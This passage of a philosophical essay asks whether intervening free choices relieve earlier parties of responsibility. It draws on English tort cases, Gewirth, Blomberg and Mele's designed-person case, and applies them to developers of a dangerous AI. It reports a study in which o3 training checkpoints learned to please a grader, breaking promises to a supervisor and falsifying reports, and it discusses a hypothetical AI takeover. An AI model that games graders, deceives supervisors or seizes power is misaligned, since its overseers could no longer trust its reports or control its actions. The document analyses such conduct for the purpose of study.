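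Denning also attacked Lord Reid's test of likelihood, with two examples that suggest likelihood is neither sufficient nor necessary for liability. A prisoner who escapes because the guards are careless will very likely steal a car nearby, drive for miles, break into a house for clothes and go on committing crimes until somebody catches him. If likelihood were enough, the Home Office would have to pay for all of it. Nobody could have called it very likely that a thief would walk into the house that Stansbie left unlocked, yet Stansbie was liable.

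Oliver came closest to stating the very-risk exception. He said that a court may attribute a stranger's act to a defendant if it was "the very thing that the tortfeasor is employed to prevent". Otherwise, he would have required the act to be very likely, and sometimes almost inevitable. A careless driver who damages someone's car can imagine a thief taking its wheels while the owner is away phoning a garage, but is not responsible for the theft just because he made it possible.

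The three-part rule explains the result in *Lamb* better than any of the judges' views on foresight. Contractors have a duty not to break water mains because water does damage. That duty is not meant to keep squatters out of houses, so Mrs Lamb's claim fails the first condition, however foreseeable the squatters were.

The House of Lords took a similar view six years later in *Smith v Littlewoods*. The retailer Littlewoods had bought a semi-derelict cinema in Scotland to redevelop the site, and left it empty. Intruders started a fire that spread to the neighbours' property. The judges held that Littlewoods was not liable, although there had been an earlier fire. They observed that if the danger had been obvious, the neighbours would no doubt have warned the owners. Lord Goff went further in the companion case, *Maloco v Littlewoods*, and said that there is no general duty to prevent other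 people from deliberately causing damage.

Lord Goff did allow for special cases, such as a relationship like the decorator's with his client, or control over the wrongdoer, as in *Dorset Yacht*. He also imagined a man who buys the fireworks for a village display and keeps them in an unlocked shed, as everyone knows. Some boys get in, play with them and burn down the house next door. Lord Goff thought the man might well be liable, because fireworks are dangerous and tempting, and interference by children was the very thing he should have guarded against.

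It can be hard to predict which careless acts will make someone liable for a later wrong. In *Topp v London Country Bus*, a 1993 judgment available on the legal database BAILII, a company left a bus unlocked near a pub with the key in the ignition. Somebody stole it and killed a cyclist. The company was not liable. Its carelessness looks worse than the decorator's, and a stolen bus is more dangerous than a stolen bracelet, but the company had not undertaken to protect the cyclist from thieves.

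Denning himself doubted *Stansbie*. He thought the householder was probably insured and should have claimed on her policy instead of pursuing a decorator "whose only fault was that he forgot to put the latch down", and he suggested that a court might no longer decide the case the same way. A 2021 Court of Appeal judgment points the other way. A man had obtained the keys and alarm code for an empty building in Leeds so that he could look round it without a chaperone. He left the street door unlocked and unwatched while he and his colleagues inspected six storeys. An intruder got in and there was a fire. A judge threw out the owner's claim, but the Court of Appeal allowed it to go ahead.

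### The American versions

Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) is an American attempt to state the exception. It provides that if the likelihood of a third person acting in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, such an act does not prevent the defendant from being liable for the resulting harm, whether the act was innocent, negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal.

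The Restatement (Third) turned this exception into something closer to the general rule. Under Section 34, when a natural force or an independent act is also a factual cause of the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A judge applying the section does not need to begin by asking whether the later act was free. The decorator is liable for the theft because the risk of theft made it careless to leave the door unlocked. He is not liable for the neighbour's fall, which was not among the risks that made it careless.

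Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, objected to the Restatement drafters' long effort to make this the only limit on liability. He argued that American courts apply three limits. A defendant is not liable if the harm would have happened without any wrongdoing, or if there was a superseding cause. The harm must also come from the "playing out" of a foreseeable risk that made the conduct wrongful, before the danger has died down. On Wright's account, a later agent's free act can still matter apart from the question of foreseeable risk.

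Both sections of the Restatement are about liability. Section 449 provides only that the third person's act does not bar liability, not that the defendant caused the harm. Section 34 assumes that the defendant and the third person were both factual causes and adds nothing more about causation. An American judge could therefore order the decorator to pay without deciding whether he was an attributive cause of the loss.

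### Did the decorator cause the loss?

Hart and Honoré would say that the thief, not the decorator, caused the loss. They class the decorator's part as occasioning harm, because he gave the thief the opportunity. He is liable because he had a duty not to give thieves that opportunity. On this reading, the very-risk exception is an exception to a rule about liability, and the thief's free act still breaks the causal chain.

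It isn't so strange to hold the decorator liable without saying he caused the harm. In his draft for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardner points out that lawyers have many words for the part someone can play in a harm, among them "occasioning", "permitting", "enabling" and "failing to prevent". The decorator's liability is also a little like that of an employer who has to pay for an employee's wrongs. Neither depends on having caused the harm, though the decorator was careless and the employer need not have been.

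Lord Hoffmann gave the opposite answer in the House of Lords' *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). Empress kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a Welsh river. A wall around the tank would have contained any spill, but for convenience the company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the wall. The tank's tap had no lock. One night in March 1995 somebody opened it, and the tank emptied into the river. The company had local enemies, but nobody ever found out who did it. The company was guilty of a crime only if it had "caused" the pollution.

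The Lords upheld the conviction. In *Empress Car*, Hoffmann argued that nobody can answer a question about causation without knowing the legal rule that makes it matter. He used *Stansbie* as an example. At the thief's trial, the cause of the loss would be his deliberate act, not the open door. But when the householder sues the decorator, the decorator's negligence is the cause, because his duty was to guard against thieves.

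Hoffmann then gave local magistrates guidance, which the High Court's *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003) sets out in full. They should not ask what *the* cause of the pollution was, because vandalism by a stranger is "not inconsistent with the defendant having caused it as well". They should ask whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. Ordinary vandalism would leave the company responsible, even if nobody could have predicted that particular incident, whereas a terrorist attack probably would not. In the 2003 case the judges applied the same test to a burst tyre on a milk tanker, which had sent about 4,000 litres of milk towards a brook. They found that burst tyres are ordinary enough to leave the chain unbroken.

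Hoffmann's test can cover both a vandal and a tyre, because all that matters under it is whether such things happen in ordinary life. Hart and Honoré, by contrast, thought that a voluntary act differs in kind from a natural event.

Other judges soon tried to use the test outside pollution law. In *R v Finlay* (2003), the Court of Appeal relied on *Empress Car* to uphold the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied heroin to a user who then injected it. If vandalism counts as ordinary, an addict's use of a full syringe certainly does too. *Causing trouble* reports that the Lords overruled *Finlay* in *Kennedy*. They explained that *Empress Car* had interpreted one statute about water pollution, under which a company could be guilty without being at fault, and had not laid down general rules about causation in criminal law.

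So *Empress Car* is a weak authority for any general claim about what people cause. But *Kennedy* did not affect *Stansbie* or *Reeves*, and judges in civil cases have continued to describe failures to keep wrongdoers out as causes of the resulting harm. In one case, a landlord let a front door fall into disrepair and burglars got in. According to Estates Gazette, the court called the landlord's breach "a substantial cause" of the tenant's loss.

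Suppose that while the decorator was out, a postman noticed the door standing ajar and could have pulled it shut. The theft would not have happened if either the postman had shut the door or the decorator had locked it. Hoffmann would say that the decorator caused the loss and the postman did not, and the main difference between them is that the decorator had a duty. A critic will object that the duty alone decides the answer, and that judges are building duty into the word "cause" just as, according to Simester, they built fault into it in *R v Hughes*.

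Hoffmann's defenders can reasonably reply that we judge failures this way all the time. If a gardener forgets to water a client's roses and they die, we say the gardener's neglect killed them, but we don't say that of the neighbours, who didn't water them either. In Dray's view, the peasant and the officials disagreed about the famine because they expected different things of the government. If expectations help to settle which failures count as causes in everyday life, judges aren't playing a trick when they let duties do the same.

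Now suppose the thief found the householder's elderly mother asleep upstairs and murdered her. The decorator might well be liable for her death, since people lock doors partly to keep out violent intruders. But hardly anyone would say that the decorator killed her, and many people would hesitate to say that he caused her death. They would find it more natural to say that he let the murderer in, which is very close to what Hart and Honoré meant by occasioning. Their account seems to fit this example better, and perhaps ordinary speech generally.

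*Reeves* supports Hoffmann's view. The English statute that lets judges reduce damages applies when a person's loss results partly from their own fault and partly from someone else's. The Lords divided responsibility for Lynch's death equally, and so treated the officers' negligence and Lynch's decision as two causes of one death. Hart and Honoré could reply that the judges were dividing liability and borrowed causal words to do it. But an equal split would be surprising if the police had merely given Lynch an opportunity and he alone had caused his death.

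On both readings, the decorator is a but-for cause of the loss and is liable for it. They differ on whether the loss is partly *his* in the sense that matters for responsibility. The cases don't settle this, but they do show that a later agent's free choice is no defence for someone who had a duty to prevent it. Anyone who uses *Stansbie* to support a stronger claim, such as that the makers of a dangerous AI would have caused whatever it chose to do, has to side with Hoffmann and accept that what people cause depends partly on what their duties were.

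### Foresight without a duty

Being able to foresee someone's free act does not by itself make a person responsible for it. An insurance company's statisticians can foresee how many burglaries London will have next year better than almost anyone, perhaps to within a few per cent, but they are not responsible for any of them. The decorator was responsible for the theft from the house he left unlocked, though he probably gave burglars no thought.

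It would be unfair to expect people to guard against something nobody could have anticipated, so a duty of this kind usually requires that the danger was foreseeable. A specific warning can also make an existing duty more demanding, as the surgeon's advice did for the officers at Kentish Town. But the duty itself has to come from something other than foresight. Stansbie had been left alone in charge of a client's house. The borstal officers and the police were holding people in custody. Lord Goff's villager had brought a pile of fireworks into the village and chosen where to keep them.

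A sceptic might say that Kennedy had a duty too. Parliament banned the supply of heroin largely because people inject it and some of them die, so Bosque's injection was arguably what the ban was meant to prevent. If that were enough, the exception would cover every dealer and leave little of the rule in *Kennedy*. The best answer is that a ban on supplying drugs applies to everybody and protects the public at large, whereas the police had a duty to look after Lynch in particular. *Empress Car* is hard to reconcile with that answer, because the pollution statute also applied to everybody, which may be another reason the Lords were keen to confine it.

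Kennedy and the officers guarding Lynch all had reason to fear that a man might die by his own act. But Kennedy had never taken charge of Bosque's safety. The officers had locked Lynch in a cell, and keeping him alive was part of their job.

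## The terrorists' threat: the doctrine as a moral principle

A court can keep a causal rule for practical reasons, as New York's judges did to protect railways when they made a careless person liable only for the first house to burn. Moral philosophers don't have such reasons. If a later agent's free choice really relieves earlier people of responsibility, the doctrine should also hold as a principle of ethics.

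The American philosopher Alan Gewirth relied on the doctrine as a moral principle in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981), which Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*. An absolute right is one that nobody may override, even to prevent a catastrophe. Sceptics point out that, for any right, we can imagine a case in which respecting it leads to disaster. Gewirth thought a mother's right not to be tortured to death by her own son would hold even then.

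In his example, a secret group of political extremists has obtained nuclear weapons. To prove it, they kidnap a leading scientist, show him the weapons and release him to tell the public. They then threaten to use the weapons on a distant city unless one of its residents, a young lawyer named Abrams, tortures his mother to death in public. They have already murdered several other prominent residents, so the threat is credible. They want to show their power and expose their opponents' morality as a pretence.

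Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse. But the thousands of other people in the city have a right to life too, and they could complain that Abrams is letting them die to avoid doing wrong himself.

### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth considered three familiar answers to this complaint and found each inadequate. The first is that Abrams foresees the deaths but does not intend them. But manufacturers who put carcinogenic additives in food don't intend the resulting deaths either, and they are still responsible for them. The second is that Abrams would be killing his mother but only letting the others die. But someone who could throw a drowning man a rope to save him, and doesn't, is to blame for his death. The third is that respecting people matters more than avoiding bad consequences. But it is hard to see how Abrams respects the people of the city if he lets them die when he could save them.

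Gewirth therefore added what he called the principle of the intervening action, citing Hart and Honoré in a footnote. Suppose A acts or fails to act, and C is harmed as a result. Under this principle, A is not morally responsible for the harm if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and produces the harm intentionally or recklessly. Gewirth reasoned that B's act is the "more direct or proximate cause" of the harm and, unlike A's, is sufficient for it.

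His argument about Abrams then goes roughly as follows:

1. If Abrams refuses, the people of the city will die only if the terrorists then use their weapons.
2. The terrorists know what they are doing and would intend the deaths.
3. When a later agent knowingly produces a harm, intentionally or recklessly, earlier people are not morally responsible for it.
4. So Abrams would not be morally responsible for the deaths in the city.
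5. Abrams violates the residents' right to life only if he is morally responsible for their deaths.
6. So Abrams violates nobody's right to life by refusing, whereas he would violate his mother's by obeying.
7. Nobody may protect some people's rights by violating another right that is at least as important.
8. So Abrams must refuse.

Gewirth thought that Abrams should refuse, but that he and the authorities should also talk to the terrorists, hunt for them and try to stop the bombing. Obeying might not save the city, because people who make such threats may break their word or make further demands. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a page of notes for an ethics class, interprets him as saying that Abrams should still refuse if there is no way to save both his mother and the city.

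Gewirth also applied the principle to a real case. Critics told Martin Luther King Jr. that he was morally responsible for the riots and deaths that followed the civil rights demonstrations he led. Gewirth replied that King's opponents were responsible, because their intervention produced the violence.

### A trivial demand, and a son who obeys

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson criticised Gewirth's article in 1982, and Gewirth defended its conclusion later that year in *There are absolute rights*. A simple way to test the principle is to apply it to other cases. In *Gewirth's absolutism*, a page of notes for a course on human rights, Green (2007) asked what the principle would imply if the terrorists had demanded something much less important, or if Abrams had obeyed.

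Suppose the terrorists only want Abrams to miss a dinner that he has promised to attend. The principle covers any act or omission, so Abrams could go to the dinner and not be responsible for any of the deaths. That result would be hard for Gewirth to accept, because he wrote in the same article that if someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a relatively unimportant promise, we should obviously break it. He could say that Abrams would be wrong to go but still not responsible for the deaths. But going would be wrong mainly because thousands of people would die as a result.

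The terrorists' choice is equally free in both versions of the story. The horror of what they ask Abrams to do makes it plausible that he is permitted to refuse in the original version. Some students at Pomona College suggested limiting the principle to cases that involve rights. That would give the right answer about the dinner, but someone would have to explain why a later agent's choice relieves people of responsibility only in those cases.

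Suppose that Abrams gives in and tortures his mother to death. He knows what he is doing and intends her death, so he is the later agent and the terrorists are the earlier ones. Taken literally, the principle implies that the terrorists are not responsible for a death they demanded. Hart and Honoré avoid this problem by requiring the later act to be free, which an act done under such a threat is not. Gewirth's version has no such requirement. He could easily have added one, but it would not have solved the problem in the dinner example.

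### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

Gewirth's reason for the principle is weaker than it looks. If A lights a bonfire and an ordinary gust of wind carries the flames to C's barn, the gust is a more direct cause of the damage than A's match, and the match would not have been enough without it. Yet few people would say that the gust relieves A of responsibility. The terrorists, unlike the gust, are responsible for what they do, so the argument seems to need the further premise that if one agent is fully responsible for a harm, other people are less responsible for it or not responsible at all. Gewirth did not state this premise, but without something like it, we can't conclude anything about Abrams's guilt from the guilt of the terrorists.

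The philosopher Michael Zimmerman attacked this premise in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). He compared it to the idea that responsibility is a pie of fixed size, with each person's slice shrinking as more people become involved. He denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility", published the same year, he argued that intervening agents have no special bearing on how responsible somebody is. He suggested that they seem special because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. That difficulty can be a good excuse, but it applies equally to a person whose bonfire spreads in a freak wind. Abrams can't use this excuse, because the terrorists have announced exactly what they will do.

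The pie is a better picture of compensation than of blame. A victim's loss has a total, so when one wrongdoer pays more of it, the others can pay less. That is why it made sense for the Lords to halve the damages for Martin Lynch's death. Blame isn't a fixed total to be divided in this way, since a murderer doesn't become less guilty by recruiting accomplices.

Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, describes a killing for which two people are each fully to blame. Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar believes the death was an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar now wants revenge. He could resist the desire, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

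Omar's decision was free, deliberate and informed, and the two men were not working together. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer of the killing. Stringer is also not responsible for it on Gewirth's principle. Yet he wanted the death, chose a method that would probably work, and succeeded in the way he had planned.

Blomberg compares this with a version in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80 per cent chance of success. Stringer moves his lips in one version and his finger in the other, but both times he acts in order to bring about Mouzone's death, and the death comes about as he foresaw. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both. Omar is fully to blame as well. If the police had caught Omar first and learned of Stringer's plan a year later, we would have started to blame Stringer without blaming Omar any less.

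The objection that people are to blame only for what they directly control would excuse Stringer for the death in both versions. He does not control Omar, but he does not control the bullet after he pulls the trigger either, since a bird might fly into its path. Omar's free choice therefore makes no difference to whether the objection excuses Stringer.

Near the end of his article, Gewirth stated a broader right that offers him a possible way out. It protects all innocent people from becoming the "intended victims of a homicidal project". There he seems to apply the principle of the intervening action only to deaths that a person foresees without aiming at them. That would let him hold Stringer responsible, but he would then have to accept that a later agent's free choice does not always relieve the earlier agent of responsibility. People who foresee a death without wanting it are less to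 blame than Stringer, but they would also be less to blame if a storm, rather than another person's choice, brought about the death. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about someone else's crime can be partly to blame for it.

None of this refutes Hart and Honoré's account of causation. Blomberg does not say that Stringer killed Mouzone, and Hart and Honoré could still say that Omar alone was the attributive cause of the death. But if Blomberg is right, they could not infer from this that Stringer is any less to blame.

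People who reject the pie can still think that the later agent behaves worse. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) imagines a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages some property. Both are responsible for the damage, but the vandal also wrongs the worker, by using his mistake for a purpose he rejects and making him liable to pay for the results. The vandal has committed two wrongs and the worker only one. If the worker had instead left the brake off and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would have been just as careless, but nobody would have wronged him. On this account, the vandal's additional wrong makes his conduct worse without reducing the worker's responsibility.

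### Refusing to help and supplying the weapons

Abrams may still be right to refuse, even if the terrorists' guilt does not reduce his. The philosopher Bernard Williams (not the lawyer Glanville Williams) gave a different kind of reason for refusing in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He argued against the doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves.

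In Bernard Williams's best-known example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other. For a utilitarian, Jim should obviously accept, because one death is better than twenty. Williams objected that this ignores the difference between Jim killing someone and the captain's men killing people after Jim has refused. On his view, each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. Without that responsibility, anyone prepared to make a bad enough threat could decide what we ought to do with our lives.

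This argument supports Abrams without treating responsibility as a fixed sum, in which the captain's guilt would reduce Jim's. But it does not support an absolute ban. Bernard Williams thought Jim probably should shoot the captive, and complained only that utilitarians found the question too easy.

His argument doesn't help someone who armed the terrorists. Suppose a dealer sold them their weapons, strongly suspecting what they were for. The terrorists' later choice is as free in relation to the dealer as to Abrams, so on Gewirth's principle neither is responsible for the deaths. But Abrams contributes nothing to the attack. The terrorists already have their weapons, and he only refuses to do what they demand in return for not using them. The dealer sold them something they needed for the attack. Abrams could satisfy the terrorists only by doing something monstrous, whereas the dealer could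 have avoided contributing by giving up a sale.

Bazargan-Forward describes a similar case, in which someone sells a rifle to a customer while suspecting that she will use it for something illicit. The customer fires at a politician she hates and kills a bystander instead. Bazargan-Forward thinks that someone who knowingly makes another person's wrong possible and more likely is at least somewhat responsible for it, and that the other person is no less responsible as a result. Gewirth might have agreed about the arms dealer. His broader right forbids "active participation" in a homicidal project, and selling nuclear weapons to people planning a massacre looks like participation, at least if the seller knows the plan.

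King's case shows that contributing to a harm is not enough to make a person responsible for it. He did more than refuse a demand. He led the demonstrations, and without them the riots would not have happened. But he was right to lead them. If an agitator organised a march because he hoped that the police would massacre the marchers, we would certainly hold him responsible for the deaths, even though the police would choose as freely as King's opponents did. King's best defence is that he did nothing wrong, and that defence does not depend on whether his opponents were guilty.

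The builders of a dangerous AI would be more like the dealer than like Abrams. They would contribute the thing that did the killing, and they could avoid contributing it by not building it. They might have a defence like King's if they had good enough reasons to go ahead, but they could not defend themselves just by pointing out that the AI was guilty too. Unlike the dealer, whose customers had already decided what they wanted, the builders would also have helped to shape what the AI wanted.

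## The designed person: when the first party makes the one who intervenes

In the human cases, the first party didn't give the people who intervened their motives. The thief wanted to steal jewellery before the decorator left the door unlocked, Bosque wanted heroin before Kennedy handed him the syringe, and the terrorists had their cause before they chose Abrams. An AI, however, has no motives until its developers train it. Hart and Honoré wrote about later agents who already had their own characters, so it isn't obvious what their rule implies when the first party made the agent who intervenes.

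### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele described an extreme case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one moment settle everything that happens afterwards. She knows both, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose act will bring about the event at that time.

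Nobody interferes with Ernie in the meantime. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer quotes Mele's description of the adult Ernie as a "mentally healthy, ideally self-controlled person" who is well informed and deliberates reliably. In another of Mele's cases, manipulators give a kind woman called Sally a murderer's values, and she kills someone. Sally is easy to excuse because the manipulators overrode the values she already had, but Ernie had no earlier values to override.

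Mele's argument about Ernie has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his zygote does not differ significantly from any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

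Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if the past determines what they do, have to reject one of the premises. Most of the debate is about the first one. Suppose an ordinary couple happened to conceive a child from a zygote exactly like Ernie's, in the same surroundings. The child would grow up to weigh the same reasons as Ernie and do the same things. If this man is responsible for what he does, it is hard to see why Ernie isn't, since they differ only in what somebody else wanted before they were born.

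Fischer thinks compatibilists can meet Mele's challenge, but he agrees that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a review of Mele's later work, he favours a positive historical condition over a negative one. A negative condition requires that something, such as brainwashing, did not happen to the person, while a positive one requires that something did, such as a process through which the person's motives became his own. Ernie had thirty years to go through such a process, but it is much less clear what would count as growing up for an AI.

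Other compatibilists accept that Ernie is not responsible and reject the second premise instead. They say Diana's purpose makes Ernie different from people nobody designed to do anything in particular. If they are right, an AI whose developers never wanted it to do harm would be more like an ordinary person than like Ernie.

Philosophers usually discuss Ernie's responsibility, but the case also raises a question about Diana's. Suppose the act is a murder. If Ernie reasons and acts like anyone else, the murder is free, deliberate and informed. Read literally, Hart and Honoré's formula then wrongly implies that the murder breaks the chain and that Diana only occasioned it, even though she designed Ernie to commit it. A lawyer could avoid this result by saying that intended consequences are never too remote, but that doesn't cover a case where Diana only wants to give Mary a son, foresees the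 murder and makes Ernie anyway. She doesn't intend the death in that case, yet it still seems to be partly her doing.

### A creator who foresees evil

Theologians have a similar problem. If God made everyone and knew what they would do, God seems responsible for the evil they do. The free will defence is that God gave people free will, so they are responsible for the evil they choose and God is not. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known modern version in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974). He argued that a world with free creatures may be worth more than a world without them, and that God can create such creatures but can't make them do only what is right, because then they would not be doing it freely.

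The free will defence claims that evil is the act of the people who choose it, and that God was justified in creating free people. The first claim resembles Hart and Honoré's rule. It depends on God not having determined what people choose, so Diana couldn't use it.

J. L. Mackie had already objected, in "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955), that since people sometimes freely choose the good, an all-powerful God could have made people who always do. Plantinga replied that God may not have had that option, because it is possible that every free creature God could have made would have done wrong at least once.

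A further objection is that a creator who foresees the evil still shares responsibility for it. Suppose a couple can have either of two children and know that one would grow up to commit a murder. If they choose that child for the colour of its eyes, they can hardly say that the murder has nothing to do with them, even if the child commits it freely. Some theologians avoid the objection by denying that God knows in advance what free people will do. Others have to claim that creating free people was worth the evil they do. That claim is about blame rather than causation, like King's defence that he was right to lead the demonstrations.

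AI developers would find it hard to use that justification. They want their systems to do what people ask and try to train other inclinations out of them, so the value of being free to choose evil is not their reason for building AI. They might say that the medicines an AI could discover justify the risk, but that defence would not rely on the AI's freedom.

### Do people care what the manipulator intended?

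Psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge someone whose act another person set up. In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw told 78 adults about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version, the government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores so that the workers will attack. In the other, it does the same damage by accident. The workers know nothing of any plan. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed, with higher numbers for stronger agreement. The average was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid.

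In another study, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but in one version the workers attacked a different village from the one it intended. Participants blamed the workers slightly more in that version (4.27 against 3.89). They blamed the government almost equally in both, so a shift of blame to the government does not explain why the workers received less when they attacked the intended village. This fits Zimmerman's view that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people, at least as a description of how people judge.

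Phillips and Shaw also asked why the plan mattered. In their last study, 300 people read one of four stories, including the one about the workers. Participants agreed much more strongly that the first party "made" the others act when it had intended the act (5.27 against 3.51). But they did not think the situation itself had put the others under any more pressure. They seem to have seen a successful planner as controlling people from a distance.

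The developers of a dangerous AI might foresee a takeover but would not plan one. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated foresight from intention in seven experiments, each with 480 people. In one of their six stories, a tourist drops a nut from the top of a skyscraper into a cup of coffee. A businessman jumps up to avoid being scalded and knocks over a table, which sends another man backwards onto the asphalt and kills him. The experiments varied what the tourist and the businessman knew and wanted. In some versions, the tourist instead drops a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman want to kill.

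Participants rated both people from 1 to 7 on causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. The table gives the average for the later person, such as the businessman. In the foresight experiment he knew Cedric would die but did not want him to, and in the other three experiments he meant to kill.

| What the earlier person's part added | Later person's rating without it | With it |
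|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing the later person's act | 3.92 | 4.20 (no significant effect) |
| Intending the later person's act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassing the later person's normal reasoning, as with the drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only bypassing brought the later person's rating below the midpoint of 4. Foresight did not significantly change that rating, but it raised the earlier person's from about 3.5 to 4.

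One version is fairly close to the position of AI developers. The tourist wants only to fluster the businessman, but foresees that the businessman will deliberately kill Cedric and drops the nut anyway. Participants rated the tourist 5.30 and the businessman 5.63 as causes of the death, so they treated both as causes even though the businessman meant to kill. This is some evidence against Hart and Honoré's view if they were describing how ordinary people think, but the story is not a very natural test because it depends on a man who would rather kill than be scalded.

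The result for bypassing may not carry over to an AI, because the drug overrides wishes the businessman already had, while Ernie had no earlier wishes for Diana to override. An experiment by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo describe, is closer to Ernie's case. Feltz compared people whose desires somebody had implanted directly, people somebody had genetically programmed, people shaped by their culture, and people in an ordinary deterministic world. Participants' average rating fell below the midpoint only for implanted desires, so they were willing to hold a genetically programmed person responsible, at least to some extent.

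According to the *Supplementary Material* for Murray and Lombrozo's article, people may pick the event nearest the harm as the main cause when the events in a chain are independent, but may pick the first event when it brought about the next one. Training an AI that later kills is an example of the second case.

### Between Diana and a parent

Ordinary parents influence their children's motives without choosing them. They don't select each gene, and friends, teachers and luck also have a large influence. Developers have far more control over an AI. They choose the material it learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour that earns a high score, and they can test each version and discard any they don't like. But unlike Diana, they can't work out in advance what the finished system will do, and it often ends up with motives they didn't want.

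*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-measured example. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and whatever led to high scores is strengthened. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or to get high scores from the grader. These two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to find a way to tell them apart.

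They did this by training copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For another, the documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, but only 9 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The later version's behaviour therefore depended much more on how the grader was described. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

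None of these versions had received safety training, so the percentages don't show how the finished product behaves. The trend towards siding with the grader was also weaker or unclear on some ordinary coding tests. But the experiment shows how training can produce a motive that nobody chose. Trying to please the grader is a good way to score well on almost any task. A model that behaves well to please the grader can earn the same score as one that behaves well for the reasons its developers intended, and when the scores are the same, training has no basis for correcting the motive.

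Developers also find it hard to instil the motives they do want. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods generalize better. Anthropic researchers reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved Claude's conduct in tests that looked nothing like the stories. Training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough by itself.

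Comparing a model with unwanted motives to a child who turns out badly despite a decent upbringing helps the developer's defense only if the motives came from somewhere other than the developer's training. A child's friends may have taught her to steal despite everything her parents taught her, but the o3 versions learned to please the grader from OpenAI's own training. As developers get better at shaping motives, they will also find it harder to claim that they could not have prevented a harmful one.

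### Whose motive is it?

According to Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person's act breaks the causal chain only if that person acts "independently of any motive to so act supplied by the defendant". Whether an AI meets this condition depends on what counts as supplying a motive.

On a narrow reading, the first party must deliberately give the later agent the motive. Diana did that in Mele's version of the story, but the developers of a dangerous AI would not have. On a broader reading, the motive need only result from what the first party did. The *Wallace* case supports the broader reading, because the acid attack gave the victim his reason to ask for death, although Wallace had not intended that.

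The broader reading does not usually extend to a burglar's parents, though developers could object that it covers too much because parents also help to make the person who acts. Moore's wording refers to a motive "to so act", which means a motive for that particular act. Parents usually give a child only the general ability to want things, and the motive for the burglary comes later, perhaps from debt or greed.

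The developers might then say the same about training, arguing that it gave the AI only a general drive, such as a desire for high scores, and that the AI worked out for itself that seizing power would serve that drive. This argument is better, but it does not seem good enough. Suppose a sales manager pays staff only for signed contracts and sacks anyone who falls behind, and one salesman starts forging signatures. The manager never wanted forgeries but did supply the motive for them, because forging is an obvious way to get what the manager rewards. The developers of an AI would have supplied both the reward and the desire for it, whereas the salesman already wanted money when he took the job.

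If the harmful motive came from training in this way, the AI's act would fail Moore's condition and would not break the chain, even if the act was free, deliberate and informed. The AI could still be responsible for what it did, just as Ernie may be responsible for a murder that Diana designed him to commit. The developers would not automatically be to blame, because blame also depends on what they knew and what reasons they had for going ahead.

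The answer would be different if someone other than the developers supplied the motive. Suppose criminals stole a harmless model and retrained it to want human extinction. The developers could then say that the criminals' free choice broke the chain of causation. But if the developers had a duty to keep the model secure, they would be in much the same position as the decorator who left the door unlocked.

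## An AI agent attacks a software project: was the choice free, deliberate and informed?

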